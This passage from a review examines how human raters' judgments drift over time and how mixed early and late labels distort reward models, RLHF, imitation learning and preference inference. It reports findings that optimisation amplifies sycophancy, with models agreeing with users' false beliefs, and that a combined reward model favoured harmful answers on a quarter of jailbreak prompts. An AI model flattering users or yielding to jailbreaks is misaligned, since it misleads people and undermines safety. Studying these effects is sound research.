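| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individuals were fairly steady too. On average, a worker's accuracy changed by about three percentage points, up or down, from start to finish. Among people who did at least 200 question-writing tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks to within 3.4 points on average.

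Practice made people faster. Those who checked answers took about 4.5 seconds per answer at first and under 3.4 by the end. People who wrote descriptions and questions also began to repeat themselves slightly more. About 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers relied heavily on stock phrases that would fit almost any image. Their work was still correct, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. A rater who compares chatbot answers could take a similar shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, and still agree with other raters most of the time.

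Hata and colleagues counted an answer as correct if most other workers accepted it. If all the workers had become more lenient together, this measure might not have changed. To check, the researchers sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time. That makes a shared change unlikely for factual questions about pictures, but it is weak evidence about questions of taste.

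The workers could also rest or leave whenever they liked. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 people, the minimum score for acceptance was either 96% or 70%, and some people could see their current score. Average accuracy was 93–95% in every group, so people don't seem to have adjusted their effort to the minimum. Of the 267 people who had the 96% minimum and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. People whose accuracy was slipping may therefore have left before they reached 100 tasks. Raters with fixed shifts can't leave so easily, so their accuracy might be less stable.

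### Sudden drops within a session

A worker's accuracy could also fall every evening and recover by the next morning without changing her long-term average. Mou and colleagues looked for changes within single sessions in the CIFAR-10H dataset. In it, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, and the data include the order of their answers.

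Average accuracy was 94.9%. Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, did more than 10 percentage points worse on their second hundred pictures than on their first. This count excludes workers who improved, though most had little room to.

Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 workers for their experiments because the accuracy of each changed clearly and in a different way. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Worker 1004 fell to about 15% correct shortly after the halfway point, close to the rate expected from guessing, and then recovered completely. Worker 54 improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Other people labelled the same pictures accurately, so harder pictures don't explain the drops.

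The researchers then tested whether their system, which can pass pictures to a person, could work around such changes. The best rule is:

pass the picture on if P(person is right at this point in the session) ≥ P(software's best answer is right)

Suppose the software labels a picture as a cat with 90% confidence. It should send the picture to a worker who is currently right 98% of the time, but not to the same worker an hour later if her accuracy has fallen to 60%. If she were always more accurate than the software, or always less accurate, tracking her accuracy would make no difference.

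One version of the system learned a separate rule for each of 50 points in the session. Another used a neural network with memory, which also learned whether the person's earlier answers had been right. Mou and colleagues tested both on simulated people whose accuracy followed the three workers' curves.

| Worker | Accuracy when the system ignores drift | With a separate rule for each point | With the memory network |
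|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The memory network produced similar gains when the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, although the gain for worker 54 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing each worker's curve in advance, which a company can't know for a new rater. The simulated people followed the same curve in training and testing, so the memory network's accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points when it wasn't told whether the person had been right. Information about recent answers helped more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added only about half a point for worker 454.

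Ordinary drift may be too small to affect whether the software should ask for help. Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's working week, based on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. When they scaled the pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, the changes were too small to affect that decision, so they had to exaggerate them to compare the methods.

### Warming up, tiring and reacting to the last item

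People who label text get faster very early. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), labelling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets. Researchers measuring slow changes should probably leave out this warm-up period.

Measurements of fatigue are harder to find. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) models how raters tire during a working day, but it uses assumed figures for the effect of fatigue because the researchers found none for the tasks they were studying.

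Giving the same label many times in a row may be a sign of fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the last two batches. For two of the three people, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch onward, when agreement was falling most steeply.

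The researchers call this autopilot, but runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label makes up 60% and the others 20% each, the average is about 1.8. A rater who had started to see more texts as negative could therefore produce the same pattern while paying full attention.

A rater's labels can also depend on the order of the texts and questions. One rater who rescored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after. Neither effect requires a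 lasting change in the rater, but either can be mistaken for one if the order changes during the project.

### Showing people the same item twice

The most direct way to find out whether a rater has changed is to show her some old items again without telling her. Language researchers rarely report doing this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

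Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four language tasks and labelled the same items again two weeks later. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time, and the rate ranged from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for deciding whether a word refers to something. Individual workers' rates were surprisingly similar, between 67.5% and 81.5%.

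This is less consistent than it may sound. On a yes-or-no question, a rater who has an independent 15% chance of departing from her usual answer each time would agree with herself about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). But the researchers deliberately chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary items.

We can't tell from self-agreement alone why a rater's labels change. Suppose she accepts or rejects 100 chatbot answers chosen at random, sees them again a month later mixed in with new ones, and changes 20 verdicts. If she is only inconsistent, roughly ten should change in each direction. If 18 change from "accept" to "reject" and only two the other way, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

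Independent checks can help show whether she has become stricter or better at spotting faults. If the 18 answers contain code that crashes, her skill has probably improved. If the code runs and she now objects to its untidy layout, her standard has changed. There may be no independent check for a question such as whether a joke is offensive. Expert labels would show whether she had moved closer to the experts' standard, which isn't the same as becoming more accurate.

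Memory causes another difficulty. A rater who sees an item again after ten minutes may repeat her earlier answer from memory, but after a month she has had more time to change. Two studies cited by Abercrombie and colleagues found that self-agreement falls as the gap between ratings grows, one over intervals from minutes to days and the other from one week to a month. Either forgetting or a gradual change of standard would produce this result.

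The timing of the repeats also determines which changes the test can detect. The two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* each saw 80 hidden repeats and gave the same label to 76% and 84% of them. Few labels changed to or from "annoying". For one annotator, three became "annoying" and four stopped being so, while for the second, two became "annoying" and none changed the other way. The second annotator's share of annoying items nearly doubled between the two batches, but the repeats could not show whether that annotator's standard had changed between them, because the researchers repeated items only within each batch. They could have tested for such a change by including some items from the first batch in the second.

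A person's own impression is a poor substitute for the test. The other annotator felt the writing became more annoying as the work went on, but their overall rate of "annoying" labels showed no lasting rise.

A repeated-item test can also miss a change that has no overall direction. If a rater becomes stricter about spelling and more relaxed about tone, the changes may cancel out. Asking for a separate score on each criterion would help reveal them. The test also doesn't show whether the rater understood the question. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent.

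### Inconsistent opinions about AI systems

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two datasets about AI systems. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. When the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

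The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which identical content received scores at least 15 points apart, and concluded that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion to report. This is plausible for a greeting, but they based the judgment largely on the content. A person might instead have decided at first that a greeting deserves a low score because it contains nothing useful, and later that it deserves full marks because nothing is wrong with it. Two or three scores are too few to rule out such a change in standards.

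Removing the least consistent raters can change the standard as well as reduce the noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so removing them would make the combined judgment stricter, whether or not their leniency was a mistake.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to find out why labellers disagree by comparing how often people agree with themselves and with each other. In theory, someone who labels an item consistently but disagrees with others has a different point of view, while an item that someone labels inconsistently may be ambiguous. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed with each other, and their final classifications were not reliably related to the consistency scores.

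### Working out the criteria while grading

People sometimes change their standard because they learn what they want by labelling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. For example, someone labelling web pages about travel may start with a clear idea of the category and then come across a page about passport photos. Whether or not she counts it as travel, she may need to go back and change her label for a page about visas.

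Kulesza and colleagues designed a tool that helps people define and refine a category as they label, by letting them organise items into groups. Across five experiments, they studied how people's concepts changed and found that people labelled more consistently with this approach than with ordinary labelling. People can still change their minds when using the tool, but it makes it easier for them to apply a decision to all the items it affects.

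In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) saw something similar when people graded a language model's output. Nine professionals who had built software with such models used a tool called EvalGen, which turns a person's criteria and thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. They had up to 40 minutes to check whether a model had correctly picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

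Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call both changes criteria drift. For example, two people began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After they saw how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" if the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

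One participant twice gave an output a bad grade that they didn't think it deserved, because they wanted to match their earlier grades. These grades would score as consistent on a repeated-item test, even though the participant had changed their mind. Raters whose employers check their consistency have an even stronger reason to match their earlier grades.

The study is too small to show how common criteria drift is. Its participants were designing their own checks, whereas paid raters usually have written guidelines and less freedom to reinterpret them. The researchers also didn't measure how many earlier grades people would have changed under their final criteria, which matters because a person can revise a criterion substantially while changing only a few grades.

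### Better informed, or just used to the outputs?

A later standard may be better because the rater has seen more. One EvalGen participant graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and discovered rules that the original instructions had left out. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme after reading several students' work. A good teacher then re-marks the essays graded before the revision.

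But the rater may also be adjusting to what the model produces. The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their expectations because the model kept breaking it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs, which change whenever developers change the model.

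A rater can also become stricter as a model improves. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites research in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer, and neither warnings nor incentives prevented this. If a chatbot stops insulting people, raters may begin to label curt answers as rude. A developer who looked only at the share of answers labelled rude might conclude that the chatbot hadn't improved.

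To help separate learning from adjustment, researchers could randomly assign raters to grade several hundred answers from either a strong model or a weak one, then ask everyone to grade the same new set. If both groups had changed their standards in the same way, they would probably have learned something about the task. If the raters who had seen the weak model were more lenient, their standard would depend on the answers they had graded earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar effect for rewards and punishments in their virtual dog experiment, though over only a few rounds.

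The researchers could also show each rater her own early and late verdicts on the same answer, without saying which came first, and ask which she agrees with and why. A reason such as "this advice is dangerous for people with asthma" would suggest that she had learned something. If she just felt that the answer was worse than usual, that would suggest her verdict changed more because she was comparing it with other answers she had seen. People can invent reasons afterwards, so this method would work best alongside the experiment.

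Even a standard that comes entirely from exposure isn't necessarily wrong. Someone who reads AI-written text all day may be irritated by a phrase that an occasional user wouldn't notice. Both are realistic readers, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* notes.

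## What mixing early and late feedback does to a learned reward

If a rater judged answers differently in January and June, a reward model trained on labels from both months will learn a blend of the two. The resulting error depends on how she changed. If she only became more consistent, the model will still rank most answers correctly but misestimate how much better one is than another. If she dropped a bad habit, the model may still learn it from the January labels.

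### An average over the rater's states

When a rater's state affects her choices, the preference that the reward model fits is an average, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk weight by how many labels come from each state:

P(A preferred to B) = average over states of 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A in that state − reward of B in that state)))

With only two states, this becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = P(A preferred in the usual state) + share of labels from the changed state × shift in preference

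For example, if 20% of the labels come from raters in a state where they are 15 percentage points more likely to pick A, the overall share of labels favoring A rises by 3 points.

These numbers are illustrations, because the paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not data from raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under long-term strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and leave advice until later. They make five predictions:

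- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows as they see more distressing material.
- The resulting style is strongest when a user describes trauma or loneliness, and weakest on factual questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation for each piece of advice or referral.
- On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support more often and refuse less.

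Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it would require companies' private records. The others are about chatbots' answers, which could be warm for reasons other than rater stress, such as a company's decision to make them warm. The planned pilot uses 200 prompts and three public versions of one model. It would test whether the proposed measures of style work, but it couldn't show that stressed raters caused the style.

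The two states in the equation could equally be a rater's first week and her tenth. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs "hidden context". One of its examples is a preference that varies with the date.

### A rater who only becomes more consistent

Suppose a rater always thinks answer A is 1 point better than answer B, but her beta rises from 0.5 to 2 with practice. She picks A 62% of the time at first and 88% of the time later. If half the labels come from each period, A wins 75% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model with beta fixed at 1 fits this rate with a gap of about 1.11. The model ranks the answers correctly, and its gap happens to be close to the rater's 1 point.

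The result is worse if she judges different topics at different times. Suppose she compares recipes as a beginner and tax advice after months of practice, and the better answer is always 1 point better. The model learns a gap of 0.5 for recipes and 2 for tax advice. A developer looking at these scores might conclude that quality matters four times as much in tax advice, although the rater never thought so.

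This can even put answers to the same question in the wrong order. Suppose the rater compares A with B early on and thinks A is better by 1.5. Later she compares C with B and thinks C is better by 1. A should therefore beat C by 0.5. But the model learns that A beats B by 0.75 and that C beats B by 2, so it ranks C above A. Direct comparisons of A and C would help correct the mistake.

Developers can avoid most of this distortion by shuffling the work so that every topic has the same mix of early and late labels. Some remains because the beginner's mistakes limit how one-sided the combined labels can be. With an equal mix, a true gap of 3 is fitted as about 2.3, which is twice, rather than three times, the fitted size of a true gap of 1.

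Giving each rater her own beta wouldn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a common way to handle differences between raters. Separate betas help if one rater is careful and another careless. But each rater's beta stays fixed, so this rater would get a single value between 0.5 and 2, and the model would still underrate the recipes.

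### A beginner who likes long answers

Now suppose the rater's beta is always 1. Answer A is again better by 1 point, but B is longer. As a beginner, she mistakes length for thoroughness and overrates B by 2 points, so B seems better by 1. With practice she stops doing this. She picks A in 27% of the early comparisons and 73% of the late ones.

| Share of labels that are early | How often A wins | Fitted advantage of A |
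|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 45% | −0.19 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 |

With equal shares of early and late labels, the model scores the two answers equally, and with 60% early labels it scores the worse one higher. A stronger bias needs fewer early labels to reverse the order. A 4-point bonus would reverse it once early labels made up about 34% of the data. A bonus of less than 1 point would never reverse the order, but it would understate A's advantage.

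A preference for length is realistic, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that length systematically confounds human preference judgments. The example assumes that the rater grows out of this preference, but real raters may not. Developers can also overcorrect for it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models penalize long answers, and that efforts to remove the bias toward length can lead a model to prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one.

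Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reward models trained on real labels that follow two standards. In a public dataset from Anthropic, half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful, and half recorded which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

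| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to recognize helpful answers, but it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. These raters had different instructions and didn't change their minds over time. But their combined labels pose the same problem as labels from a rater who had changed, because the model's input didn't show which standard a label followed.

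The researchers could detect the mixture without knowing which labels belonged to which standard. They trained another kind of reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer who saw a similar fall after adding a new month of labels might suspect that something had changed, but couldn't tell from the fall which standard was better.

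### Why more labels don't help

If a company collects ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the averages stay the same. In the first example, A still wins 75% of comparisons, so the fitted gap stays at 1.11. In the second, the extra labels make the model more likely to learn the wrong order. With 100 labels, 60 of them early, A has about a one-in-eight chance of winning the majority by luck. With 1,000 labels, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

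More labels do help if the standard stays fixed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a large reward model choose between answers, and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. The improvement in the resulting answers grew roughly with:

√(the smaller of log(number of comparisons) and the divergence budget)

The divergence budget limits how far training can move the language model from its starting point. If the budget is large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the improvement by only about 40%. The theory allows for random mistakes in the labels, as long as the standard used to label doesn't change.

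Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging works if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Unlimited comparisons will then generally rank the answers by their average value. A beginner's length bonus breaks this condition because it favours long answers. They also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone.

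A comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers the answer she picks. Suppose she gives 60% of her labels while she finds a warning about drug interactions slightly annoying, and 40% after learning that it could save someone's life. If she always picks the answer she prefers at the time, the version without the warning wins 60% of the comparisons. The average of her opinions might strongly favour the warning, but the labels would be the same if her later preference for it had been slight.

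Hiring more raters doesn't solve the problem if they all change in the same way, which is likely when they start together and receive the same instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that shared conditions make it harder to measure a shift. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group, so they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

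Extra labels do help if they all come later. In the length example, a company with 600 early labels and 400 late ones would restore the right order by collecting just over 200 more late labels, though A's advantage would still look much smaller than it is.

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) simulated a change of standard. They spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps. One reward model chose the better answers before a certain step, and a different one chose them from then on. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on these comparisons with direct preference optimization, which fits a language model to preference labels without training a separate reward model.

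When the two reward models disagreed about most pairs and the change came late, ordinary training mostly taught Llama 2 the old standard. In such experiments, it was up to about 20 percentage points less accurate on the new standard than a version trained with more weight on recent labels. When the change affected 70% of the pairs or fewer, the two versions did about equally well, so a smaller change may do little harm.

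Son and colleagues also simulated gradual change by moving from one country's survey answers to another's. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference. Developers may therefore need to do more than date each label.

### How optimization enlarges a small bias

Training a language model towards high-scoring answers can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, despite the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if a bias changes the difference in reward between two answers, then in the ideal case training changes their relative odds by this factor:

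exp(change in reward difference ÷ penalty strength)

In one example, a bias raises the preference for an answer from 50% to 53%, which changes the reward difference by only about 0.12. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used, that change makes the answer about 3.3 times as likely relative to the alternative.

In the length example with 60% early labels, the worse answer scores 0.19 higher than the better one. If the language model initially gives both answers equally often, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 makes it give the worse one about 86% of the time, although the raters chose that answer in only 55% of comparisons. A stronger penalty would reduce this effect but would also limit what the model learns from correct labels.

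With the purely inconsistent rater's reward model, training still pushes the chatbot towards better recipes and better tax advice, but less strongly for recipes. Its recipes might therefore improve less, without getting worse than they were at the start.

Trained systems provide good evidence that optimization strengthens biases in a reward model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. On roughly 30–40% of them, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the mistake. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one.

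Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on prompts where it favoured correction. The mathematical analysis assumes unlimited preference data, so the effect doesn't depend on having too few labels. The experiments don't show where the bias came from, or whether practised raters would have less of it.

Strong optimization against a learned reward can make a model's answers worse even when the rating standard is fixed. Aouad and colleagues describe experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the labels came from a scorer that never changed. The reward model trained on those labels was still imperfect, and the true quality of the model's answers first rose and then fell as training moved it further from its starting point. A rater whose standards change adds another source of error.

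### Learning from a teacher who settles down

Early feedback does less harm if the teacher gradually stops changing and training continues. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, proved a result of this kind for robots that learn by imitation. One of their examples of such a teacher is a person who starts out unfamiliar with a remotely operated robot's controls.

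In each round, the robot tries the task, and the supervisor labels each situation the robot reached with the action it should have taken. The robot then updates its policy. Its loss is the average squared distance between its actions and the supervisor's. Its regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy it could have used throughout.

The robot should be learning to act as the final supervisor would, but most of its labels come from earlier versions of the supervisor. The theorem limits how much this can cost:

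regret judged by the final supervisor ≤ regret judged by each round's supervisor + 4D × total change

D is the largest possible distance between two actions. The total change is the sum, over all rounds, of the average distance between the actions the supervisor recommended in that round and the ones the final supervisor would recommend.

Suppose D is 1 and the supervisor's actions in round i are at most 1/i away from the final ones. The extra term is then at most about 0.21 per round after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 1,000. If a standard learning method makes the ordinary regret per round shrink towards zero, the regret judged by the final supervisor shrinks too.

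But if the supervisor always shifts by a distance of 0.5 halfway through training, however long training lasts, the extra term is 1 per round, and more rounds don't reduce it. Similarly, the length example fails because early labels always make up the same share of the data. The outcome depends on whether the teacher's later behaviour eventually dominates, as well as on how much data there is.

The guarantee limits how large the shortfall can be but doesn't predict its actual size. It requires only that the supervisor's behavior settles, so it still holds if the supervisor settles into a bad habit, which the robot then learns. The proof also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which typically isn't true of neural networks. The researchers also prove a stronger version that compares the robot with the best policy for each round separately, but it further assumes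 that small changes in the policy lead to only small changes in the situations the robot reaches.

Balakrishna and colleagues tested the approach with an algorithm, PETS, as the supervisor instead of a person. PETS learns to predict how a robot will move and uses those predictions to plan its actions. It improves with data but is slow, so the researchers trained a faster policy to imitate it as it improved. They ran the tests in simulation, where a PR2 robot reached for a target or pushed an object, and on a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which did reaching tasks with one or two arms.

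The fast policy performed nearly as well as PETS in all of these tasks. It ran up to about 80 times faster in simulation and about 1.5 times faster on the surgical robot, whose hardware limited the gain. Neural networks worked well even though they don't fit the proof's assumptions.

These experiments show that a robot can learn from a supervisor that is still improving, but they don't measure how much the early labels hurt its learning. To measure that, the researchers could have trained a second policy on the same situations, using only labels from the final version of PETS. Relabeling thousands of old situations would be easy for a program but much harder for a person, who would get tired and whose labeling might change again along the way.

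## Inferring what people want while they are still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that she already knows how to get what she wants. If a beginner takes a detour because she doesn't know the short cut, the method can wrongly infer that she prefers the longer route. An algorithm that modelled her as still learning the routes could attribute the detour to ignorance, and treat her later switch to the short cut as evidence that she wants to arrive quickly.

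Even perfect behaviour doesn't show exactly what a person wants. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, point out that infinitely many reward functions explain it, including one that gives every action a reward of zero. A beginner's behaviour is harder to interpret, because the system must also separate what she wants from what she knows. But her behaviour also changes after she sees the results of her actions, which gives the system extra evidence.

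### Apples, bananas and a second try

Giles and Chan illustrate this with two actions and two kinds of fruit. Action A usually produces an apple and action B usually produces a banana, but sometimes the results swap. The person prefers one fruit, and the learner sees her actions and the fruit she gets. Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her, the other is worth −1, and her beta is 2.

If she is new to this, she values both actions at 0, so her first choice is random and reveals nothing. Say she picks A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she now values A at 1 and still values B at 0, and the Boltzmann formula gives:

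P(A again) = exp(2 × 1) / (exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 0)) = 0.88

If she dislikes apples, she values A at −1 and picks it again with probability 0.12. A learner that started with even odds should assign 88% probability to her liking apples if she picks A again, and 88% to her liking bananas if she switches to B.

A learner that treats her as an expert gets this wrong. Suppose the results never swap, and she picks A, gets an apple and switches to B. After her first choice, this learner is 98% sure that she likes apples, although she was only guessing. Her second choice is equally strong evidence for bananas, so the learner goes back to 50%, where it started.

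A beginner can even reveal more about what she wants than an expert does. The table shows how often each person's choice matches her preference. For the beginner, it counts only the second choice.

| How often the results swap | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 98% | 88% |
| 25% of the time | 88% | 88% |
| 40% of the time | 69% | 88% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 88% |

When the results swap half the time, the two actions are equally good. An expert knows this and chooses at random, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she likes. A beginner who doesn't know this tends to repeat an action that gave her the fruit she likes and avoid one that didn't, and this superstition reveals her preference. At lower swap rates, an expert's first choice is informative too, so over two choices the beginner reveals more only if the results swap more than about 32% of the time.

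### Crossing a slippery grid

Giles and Chan also simulated people crossing a five-by-five grid with a hole and two goal squares. The ground was slippery, so a step sometimes went sideways. Each goal was worth between 0 and 4 points, which made 25 possible reward functions, and the learner started by giving each one a probability of 4%. Some simulated people knew the grid from the start, and others learned it through Q-learning.

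When the learner watched a beginner but assumed she was an expert, it assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Mistaking an expert for a beginner was about as bad. The beginner's earliest attempts were the most misleading, which Giles and Chan see as a good reason to let people practise before recording starts.

The learner didn't need an exact model of how the person learned. Giles and Chan varied how far ahead the simulated person looked when she judged an action. At a setting of 0, she used the immediate reward and her current estimate of what would follow, and at 1 she used all the rewards that actually followed. When her true setting was 0.5, a learner that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, which is five times the starting probability but still far from certainty. The most mistaken assumptions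 did about as badly as assuming that she wasn't learning.

Whether beginners or experts revealed more about what they wanted on the grid depended on how consistently they chose. Beginners could reveal more when choices were less consistent (a beta of 2), but experts revealed more when choices were more consistent (a beta of 10). In small random environments, one attempt by a beginner revealed less than one by an expert, but 200 attempts revealed more. Giles and Chan suggest that an expert's choices repeatedly show the best thing to do, while a beginner's changes show how she felt about many different experiences.

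All of these people were simulated, and the learner knew their beta and what they believed at the start. A real person who demonstrates folding a towel has folded towels before, and the learner doesn't know which habits she brings.

### What the theory guarantees

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can infer about a person's preferences with weaker assumptions about how the person learns. Their learner sees what the person does but not her reward. They prove results for two models of the person.

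A no-regret person may choose badly at first, but her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the reward she missed by not taking the best action every time:

regret after T choices = T × reward of the best action − total reward received ≤ f(T)

Here f(T) is a limit that grows more slowly than T. For example, someone who tries ten restaurants and then always eats at her favourite is a no-regret person.

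The learner can assume that her best action is whatever she did last. It then makes the same choices as she does, one step later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and she loses at most f(T) in total over T steps, the learner loses at most f(T) + 1. For example, if she loses at most 20 points over 1,000 meals, the learner loses at most 21. A similar limit holds for tasks with several situations, where the learner copies what she last did in each one. This guarantee is useful but modest, because the learner is only imitating her.

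The learner can't always recover how much she values everything else. Suppose she orders soup every day and never orders the salad. Soup may be worth 1 to her and salad 0, or both may be worth 0.5. She has no regret in either case, so the learner can't tell which is true. However long it watches, its average error (the straight-line distance between the predicted and true pairs of values) will be at least 0.35 in one of the two cases. This matters when the soup runs out and the learner has to decide whether she would mind having the salad.

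The person in this proof orders one of her best options from the first day, so she isn't really a beginner. The impossibility therefore arises because the no-regret condition also covers people who never try anything else, not because she is learning. A beginner who explores may reveal more, as in the fruit example, but only if the learner makes further assumptions about how she responds to what she finds.

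A Boltzmann person makes choices according to her current estimates of their value, and these estimates approach the true values over time. Her beta stays the same, so she never entirely stops picking worse options. How often she picks them shows how much worse they are:

estimated reward of A − estimated reward of B = ln(times she chose A ÷ times she chose B) ÷ beta

If her beta is 1 and she orders soup 73 times and salad 27 times, the learner estimates that soup is worth about 1 point more.

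This method mixes early and late choices. Mixing early and late preference labels causes lasting errors if the early labels remain a fixed share of the data. Here, however, the person's total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so her early mistakes gradually stop mattering. If her total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, going from 100 to 10,000 choices reduces the upper limit on the learner's average error by a factor of about seven.

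The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option, and it is weaker if she rarely picks some of them. For example, if salad is worse by 1 point, the limit on the learner's error is at least eight times as large with a beta of 5 as with a beta of 1, because at 5 she hardly ever orders salad. The learner also needs her beta, because consistent choices and strong preferences otherwise look the same. The proof also keeps beta fixed, so it doesn't cover someone who becomes more consistent with practice.

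Abdel Sadek and colleagues make two conjectures about how well a learner can predict the choices a Boltzmann person will make once her estimates are correct. One covers repeated choices in a single situation, and the other covers tasks with several situations. In both cases, they conjecture that the learner's total prediction error can be kept to growing with the square root of the number of choices. Unlike the limit they proved, the conjectured limit doesn't get worse when the person rarely picks an option.

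### Real people in an auction

Economists used the no-regret idea earlier to estimate what advertisers think a click is worth. The usual methods assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own bid. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos assume only that bidders learn in a way that leaves them with little regret.

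Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested this assumption on 120 people in simulated advertising auctions. They told some participants what a click was worth, between 21 and 45 coins, and let the others work it out from their earnings. Groups of five competed in one auction per second for 25 minutes. The researchers had assigned the values, so they could check their estimates against them, which is rarely possible with real preferences.

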